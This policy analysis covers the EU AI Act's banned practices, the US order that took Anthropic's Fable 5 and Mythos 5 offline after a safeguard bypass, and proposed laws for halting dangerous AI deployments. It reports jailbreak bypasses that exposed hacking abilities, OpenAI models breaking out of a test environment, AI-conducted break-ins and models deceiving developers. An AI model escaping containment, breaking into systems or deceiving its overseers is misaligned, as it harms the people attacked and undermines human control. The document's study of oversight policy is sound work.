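The ban on real-time remote biometric identification covers the use of these systems but not their sale. A company may sell live face recognition to a European police force, and the police are responsible for using it lawfully.

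"Remote" identification means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count. "Real time" includes short delays, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but the Act sets no limit in minutes. Article 5 doesn't ban searching recorded footage later, though the Act classifies this as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The ban covers only law enforcement use in places open to the public.

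Police may still use live identification when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people, or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

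A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass a law allowing them. The police then have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start using the system and request permission within 24 hours, but if permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. No authority may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

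These are serious safeguards, but even a "targeted" search for one person involves scanning everyone who passes the cameras. Suppose police look for a murder suspect in a station that 100,000 people pass through each day, and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. It will flag about ten innocent people a day and at most one suspect.

The Act's research exemption does not cover a city that tests the technology in real conditions before adopting it. The Commission gives the example of a municipality that tests face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. The Act applies in full to this test unless the city uses one of the Act's special testing schemes.

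### Enforcement and its record

Each member state had to name a market surveillance authority for AI by 2 August 2025. These authorities are part of the system that keeps unsafe products off the market. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to one. In cross-border cases the Commission can decide whether a practice is banned, which should keep a product from being legal in one member state and illegal in another.

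The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, gave many of the largest cases to the Commission's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, copy records and demand access to a system. It can also charge a firm that defies an order up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a firm with annual turnover of €10 billion.

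For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, Jarovsky points out that the limit is whichever figure is lower. A nudification site that takes in €2 million a year would pay at most €140,000. That may be less than it earns in a month, so an order to withdraw the product probably matters more than the fine.

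Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a police force in some countries could break the face-recognition ban without risking a fine.

No fine under Article 5 appears to have become public by early December 2026, 22 months after the first bans took effect. Firms may have dropped banned products in advance, or regulators may not have looked very hard. The rules on fines applied only from August 2025, and some countries are still not ready. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the nudification ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law, almost 16 months after the deadline for naming an authority.

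The Commission has been more active on general-purpose models, where its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright. These were the first enforcement actions under the new powers, but they concerned the separate duties on these models, not the bans.

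### How the nudification ban was added

In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including children. None of the eight existing bans clearly covered this. The closest was the ban on manipulation, but it applies only if the system distorts somebody's decisions, and a fake nude image can humiliate its victim without influencing any decision.

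The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. Members of the European Parliament then asked for a ban on "nudifier" systems, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and a Belgian minister backed the so-called "Grok amendment" in talks among governments. Negotiators had agreed on the package by 7 May 2026, when the European Commission published *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The package was signed on 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban applied from 2 December.

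The EU reached a political agreement about four months after the scandal, and the ban began to apply 209 days later. Formal approval and signing took 62 of those days, publication and entry into force took 19, and the remaining 128 gave firms and regulators time to prepare. The original eight bans began to apply more than 45 months after the Commission's proposal in April 2021.

Eleven months is probably close to the fastest the EU can manage under its normal procedure. A suitable bill was already in progress, and legislators were rushing to pass it because the duties they wanted to postpone would otherwise have applied from 2 August. Few people were willing to defend nudification apps. A ban on releasing a type of frontier model would face much stronger opposition and might have to wait for its own bill. Even eleven months is a long time in AI. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude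 Opus 5 in less. Legislators could cut some of the 128 days in an emergency, but companies would then have less time to build safeguards and regulators less time to prepare.

The final text covers cases like Grok's through its clause on general image generators. According to the recitals, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. These safeguards could include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. The required level of protection will therefore rise as the technology improves, without a new law.

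The provider is responsible only if users can get the material "without requiring significant technical modification". Rephrasing a request is clearly not a significant modification, while retraining a model on pornography probably is. Many cases will fall in between, such as downloading a small add-on file and attaching it to an open-weight model, which a user can do in a few minutes.

The AI Act may also leave a gap for private users, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that criminal activity is never purely personal, but that the exemption can cover other unlawful acts. The ban may therefore apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate only if doing so is a crime in that country. The provider of the app would be liable either way.

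A tester who checks whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material may create some. The recitals allow such tests where national law provides a defence, so a safety team's legal position could vary between member states.

### Objections to Article 5

Some critics say the bans are weakest against the state. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The ban on live face recognition therefore applies to police who use it to solve crimes, but not to a private contractor who runs the same software for an intelligence agency. Defenders usually reply that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so legislators had little choice. The Court of Justice also limits what governments can call national security, and has ruled that road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify.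 The exclusion is still serious, because citizens are least able to challenge surveillance that is secret.

The ban on emotion recognition has a similar weakness. It protects employees and students but not suspects in police interviews or migrants at borders. Police and border uses are generally classed as high-risk instead, and the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027.

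Firms object to the cost of compliance. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, complying with the AI Act has been harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Those problems mostly concern high-risk systems. A ban costs very little for a firm that has no interest in the banned practice, but a firm whose product comes close to it, such as the maker of a companion app, has to pay lawyers to interpret "significant harm". More examples and published decisions would probably help these firms more than repealing the bans.

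A more basic objection is that Article 5 mostly limits uses, while many of the worst dangers come from what models can do. It doesn't ban releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, or one that breaks into computers. Banning a use such as social scoring has the advantage of not depending on tests that soon go out of date. But it does little about a model that causes harm nobody asked for, or one whose users are beyond the reach of European courts. For such models, the EU relies on a separate part of the AI Act.

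### Duties on models with systemic risk

The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever product it is used in. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

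A provider that meets these duties may release the model, however capable it is. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers comes closer to a red line. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable, and the risks they must consider include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does under its own safety framework.

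The penalties are lower too. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €700 million for a banned nudification tool, but only €300 million for failing to control the risk that its model helps someone cause a pandemic. This difference makes sense if Article 5 is for acts that are always wrong and the other duties are for risks that firms can manage, but less sense if fines should reflect the size of the possible harm.

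*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the break-ins of 2026 as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Article 5 does not specifically forbid an AI system to break into someone else's computer, so the Commission would have to rely mainly on the duties elsewhere in the Act on testing, security and reporting. Its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

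The Commission can also restrict access to a model in the EU. This could stop a dangerous deployment, but the law doesn't name a capability that would automatically trigger a restriction, so a developer can't know in advance exactly which test result would keep its model off the European market.

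## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. There was no published limit for the models to have crossed, whereas the European Commission acts under a public statute.

### The executive order of 2 June

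Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

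Trump's order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or "preclearance" for releasing a model. An article in Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created one without a statute. But the order also left every department's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could use one of them ten days later without formally contradicting the president.

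The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified threshold with the EU's public criteria. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but the threshold is secret too, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, one week into the agencies' 60 days. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

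In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks. The company had warned at launch that narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable.

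Researchers at Amazon soon found a bypass and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model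 inside or outside the United States. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Anthropic cut off Americans, which Commerce had not told it to do, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order was a strange remedy for a weakness in a model's safeguards, because an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept Fable running in the United States without fixing the weakness.

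### The "is-informed" letter

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce usually uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the chip designer Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025. The letters are quick to issue, and keeping them private makes sense when publicity would warn a suspect buyer. That reason for secrecy hardly applies to an AI model, because all its users notice when it goes offline.

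The letter relied on two legal powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export control expert cited by the Miami Herald. The second comes from a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

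The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several parts of the order as new. Commerce appeared to be controlling an AI model itself, whereas an earlier rule had covered only a model's parameters. It was also treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The licence requirement also covered every foreign person in the world, although the regulation concerns particular countries.

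Commerce's best reply is probably that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs.

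No court ruled on these questions before Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) released, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

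The public learned the legal grounds only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Outsiders still could not tell which military-intelligence uses worried Commerce. The department did not publish Amazon's findings or its own evidence, and it did not say what Anthropic had to fix or whether another company's model with the same weakness would get the same treatment.

### Recklessness or a minor flaw

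A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Sources told the channel that the government had made clear this launch would be the first test case for the new executive order. According to the government, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, and Anthropic dismissed the concerns.

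David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a similar account. He said the administration issued the order reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused its request, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

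There is a reasonable case for the order. A major cloud company had just warned the Treasury that a model released three days earlier, and already used by a huge number of people, might help people attack computer systems. Officials could not know how serious the bypass was, and Anthropic, which considered it harmless, was selling the model.

Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. According to the company, the bypass exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling models for weaknesses of this size would stop nearly every new frontier release. People close to Anthropic told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also said, in a statement in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that the government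 had explicitly approved Fable's release.

Anthropic gave more detail after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the 12 June statement left out. Every model that Anthropic tested could also write such code.

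The two sides' accounts of Anthropic's conduct conflict less than they seem to, because a company can refuse to withdraw a product while offering to repair it. Each side would then describe the same phone calls differently.

Anthropic's claim that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5 conflicts with the claim that it opened up the model's full abilities. Anthropic's claim is more convincing because the company names the models it compared, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the repair. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and the government has not published evidence that would let an outsider check either claim.

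### The exemption and the return

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter allowing Mythos 5 to go to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and allowing Anthropic's foreign staff to use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained under the controls. Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the aim was to control who used the technology, since Mythos had only ever gone to a small group.

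Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the shutdown at 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for joint research.

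Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a bypass. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the bypass Amazon found would score low on at least the first two criteria.

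### GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick sent the second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group instead of openly, as it had planned. The government had asked for the limits, and officials had to approve each customer, with about 20 partners at the start, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government process to "become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. The company went along because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did not cross the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework. But OpenAI said such tests can't capture every way of using a model, and gave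 that as a reason of its own for releasing in phases.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

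That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that declined a request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the review is voluntary in name only, though the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

### The unpublished framework

As of mid-October, the administration appears to have published no criteria for stopping a model. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, according to The Next Web, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies.

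Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people at those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that companies could not scan or photograph the document and that it had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

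Secrecy may also discourage firms from taking part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies outside the meetings might not volunteer for a review whose terms they don't know. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the Anthropic controls, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages that revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the details outsiders didn't know.

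### What acting without a published line achieved

Discretion let officials respond quickly to a problem that no legislator had described in advance. They went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day and a half, whereas the EU took eleven months to ban nudification apps. The government also gained a repaired filter and Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation.

A quick stop can be right even on weak evidence. Suppose a shutdown does users 1 unit of harm a day, and a serious bypass would do 50 units a day beyond what attackers can already do with other models. If officials see a 5% chance that the bypass is serious, leaving the model up does an average of 2.5 units of harm a day, so they should stop it. If testing cuts the chance to 1%, the average falls to 0.5 and the model should come back. The stop is justified only while officials are waiting for better evidence,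 and Anthropic says it had already compared Fable with other models on the day of the order. The government may have had good reasons to take 18 days, but nobody else can tell without its evidence.

The comparison with other models is also the weakest point in the government's case. Jassy had raised concerns about the whole industry, but an official said the administration was unlikely to impose the same restrictions on other AI firms, according to a report in The Information cited by GDN Online. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, taking Fable offline did little to hinder attackers. The government may have known something that made Fable different, but its silence left room for the suspicion that it was punishing a company it disliked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell which motive was behind the order.

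Other developers could not learn from the order how serious a bypass has to be to trigger one, or how long they would have to fix it. They also could not tell whether they could rely on government approval. Anthropic believed it had approval for Fable, but a month later the White House said that no such approval exists. The only clear lesson was to agree when officials call, which may have little to do with safety.

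Customers had no warning and no date for Fable's return. HSF Kramer advises businesses to make contingency plans for losing American AI tools, and those outside the United States have the most reason to. Foreign governments were in a similar position. The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries, so on its face it covered the British institute that had helped to test Fable's safeguards. It is unclear whether any foreign government will get early access to models under the new framework.

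Most of this ignorance was avoidable. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control that applies to every developer, using an existing holding category in the export rules. Officials could still have sent the letter on 12 June and published the criteria a few weeks later, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

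## Giving an authority the power to stop a deployment

The US Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 using a power that Congress created to control exports. A law for stopping dangerous AI deployments would have to specify who decides, when they can act, whose evidence counts, who has to prove what, what the authority can order and how a firm can appeal.

### Who decides, and when

A minister can act within hours and answers to voters, but also has the most political incentive to spare one company or punish another. An agency with technical staff is better able to apply the same tests to every developer, though a minister may be able to dismiss its head. Judges are the hardest to pressure, but they must wait for someone to bring a case, and few can assess a test of an AI model's biological skills.

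A US bill would have specialists define an AI emergency before a politician could declare one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The secretary would decide in consultation with officials including the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. But the agency is part of the same department, so the secretary could pressure the people writing those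 rules.

The authority probably needs the power to act both before release and in an emergency. If it can act only before release, it can do nothing about a weakness that somebody finds three days after launch, as happened with Fable. Emergency powers alone would come too late for any model whose parameters are already public.

A review before release also needs a deadline, and the law has to specify what happens when the authority misses it. Under US merger law, two companies that notify the government of a deal can usually complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information or sue. Under US drug law, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes. The merger approach protects firms from slow officials, but a dangerous model could get through because the office was busy. The drug approach prevents that, but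 an understaffed office could block a release just by not finishing its review. A legislature could use the merger approach for models that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can withdraw those later, and the drug approach for open-weight releases.

### Whose evidence, and who has to prove what

Developers know their models best but want to sell them. Government testers have no product to sell and may have classified intelligence about attackers, but they depend on companies for access to the models. Outside evaluators avoid some of these problems if they are truly independent.

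The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed AI safety bill in the House, relies on independent evaluators. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the shutdown bill. According to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), each "very large" developer would have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would continually assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Licensing would screen out unqualified verifiers, but developers would still choose their own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings proved far too generous.

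Proposals differ most on who has to prove what. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted developers to prove that their most advanced systems were suitable for release, and auditors to have the authority to prohibit their release. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), Senate negotiators have considered a milder proposal that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

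The standard of proof may matter more than the burden of proof, though it gets less attention. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as withholding a safe one, and that a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Blocking it is better when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/101 (about 1%). In most American civil cases, the side with the burden has to show that its claim is more likely than not. An agency that had to meet that standard could not block a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous.

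Moving the burden of proof to the developer would not change this result, because a developer that showed its model was 60% likely to be safe would win. "More likely than not" is the right standard only when the two mistakes are equally bad. For catastrophic risks, the law should require the developer to show safety to a much higher standard, such as the "clear and convincing evidence" that US courts demand in some cases. The burden still matters when there is hardly any evidence, because then whoever bears it loses.

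### What an authority can order, and how a firm appeals

The authority could order something much narrower than a full shutdown, such as delaying a launch, limiting a model to approved customers, turning off one feature or requiring a stronger filter. The options depend on what the developer has built. For example, Anthropic cut off every user in June because it couldn't check nationality. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the shutdown bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the model down completely. An official has less reason to stop every use of a model if the developer can suspend just one kind.

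An order to stop a deployment should also include the conditions for lifting it. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. When it lifted the ban in November 2020, it published the software, wiring and training changes that airlines had to make before flying the plane again. Commerce's letter about Fable did not specify what Anthropic had to fix.

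Fines for defying an order have to exceed what a firm earns by ignoring it. The shutdown bill sets a maximum of $20 million a day for defiance and $2 million a day for lacking the required controls. A company that takes in $10 billion a year from a model earns about $27 million a day from it, so on revenue alone it could pay the larger fine and keep operating the model. A judge could also issue an injunction and punish managers who disobeyed it, which would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

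The law has to settle whether an order stays in force while a court hears an appeal. If an appeal suspends the order, a firm can keep a dangerous model on the market by filing one. If the order stays in force, the firm may win after six months, when its model is out of date. A provisional order reduces both problems. The authority can issue it at once, but it lapses after a short, fixed period unless a judge confirms it. The judge and a security-cleared lawyer for the firm should both be able to see classified evidence. Otherwise the firm will have to respond to evidence that nobody on its side has seen.

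### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, sets out a fuller design and is addressed mainly to the US federal government. It covers companies that develop models needing more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually.

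The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Developers would test their models for all four and publish the results. They would also publish their own safety frameworks, a report with each major release, and an overall risk report at least every six months. They would have to start engaging at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and the evaluator would publish a review of the latest risk report.

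The agency could act after any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

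The agency could then seek fines, ban the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to limit this power. The agency might have to sue for each remedy, with provisional orders available for imminent catastrophic risks. It might also have to treat equally capable models alike, and firms could get fast court review. Under what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

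The first three violations concern procedure, which makes them fairly easy to prove. An official can check whether a report exists without settling how dangerous the model is. The fourth concerns danger, and under cabined discretion the agency could not act on it until somebody else had found the danger. If a lenient evaluator with good credentials and full access concludes that the risk is low, the agency can do nothing, even if its own scientists disagree. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop around for lenient evaluators. Having agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random would help a great deal, but Anthropic only suggests this.

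The framework's definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap. Developers would have to report the theft or malicious modification of a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed from July onwards probably fit none of these, because nobody was hurt, the damage was not catastrophic and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

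Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules because it would have to follow them. It published them in the same month that the government took two of its products offline, and a ban on treating developers differently for reasons unrelated to their models would protect it from this happening again. Large companies can also afford evaluations more easily than new rivals can, though the size thresholds exempt the smallest companies. But some of the framework goes against Anthropic's interest, since complying would not make a developer immune from lawsuits and penalties would rise with global revenue.

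These rules may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic would require a report on each major release only when a developer deploys a model for general access. The six-monthly risk reports would cover internal models that are "substantially riskier" than the company's public ones, but the company could use such a model for months before reporting it. The fourth violation covers models "as deployed", which a court might or might not read to include internal use. A legislature could fix this by adding "including by the developer itself" and requiring a report before internal use begins.

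### Proposals before Congress

By October Anthropic had gone from listing options to writing a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Anthropic chose the less strict option on several points. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

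The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The lighter draft is hard to reconcile with that condition. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

| Proposal | Who acts | When | Orders and penalties include | Status in early December 2026 |
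|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | After one of four violations | Fines, a ban on further models, limits on models in use | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | After a breach of the developer's duties | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | In two House committees |
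| Emergency-shutdown bill | Homeland Security secretary | In certain emergencies, including loss of control | Shutdown or limits, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance | In committee |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | When it judges a model unsafe | Blocking a release | In negotiation, with no text public by mid-September |
| Anthropic's October draft | Federal government, through a court | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Blocking a model | Leaked, with a partial rewrite promised |

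A law can define "imminent" more broadly than people normally use the word. The bill text in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present for years without a disaster being close, so an authority could use a power tied to this definition quite early. A judge who took "imminent" in its everyday sense might wait until an attack was days away.

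The proposals also cover different companies. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. Under the act, a developer is "large" if it has earned over $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on developing AI in the past three years, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The shutdown bill generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

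Both bills therefore have a revenue test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion building a model, used it only for its own research and sold nothing would avoid the shutdown bill and the FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers. Those duties include reporting catastrophic risks from internal use, but this laboratory wouldn't count as a large developer. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because high spending alone is enough.

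The Senate draft is harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names three senators leading the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They were still discussing how much power the government should have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The bill would impose a duty of care, a standard rather than a red line, and would override state AI laws.

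None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on kill switches were still in committee in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

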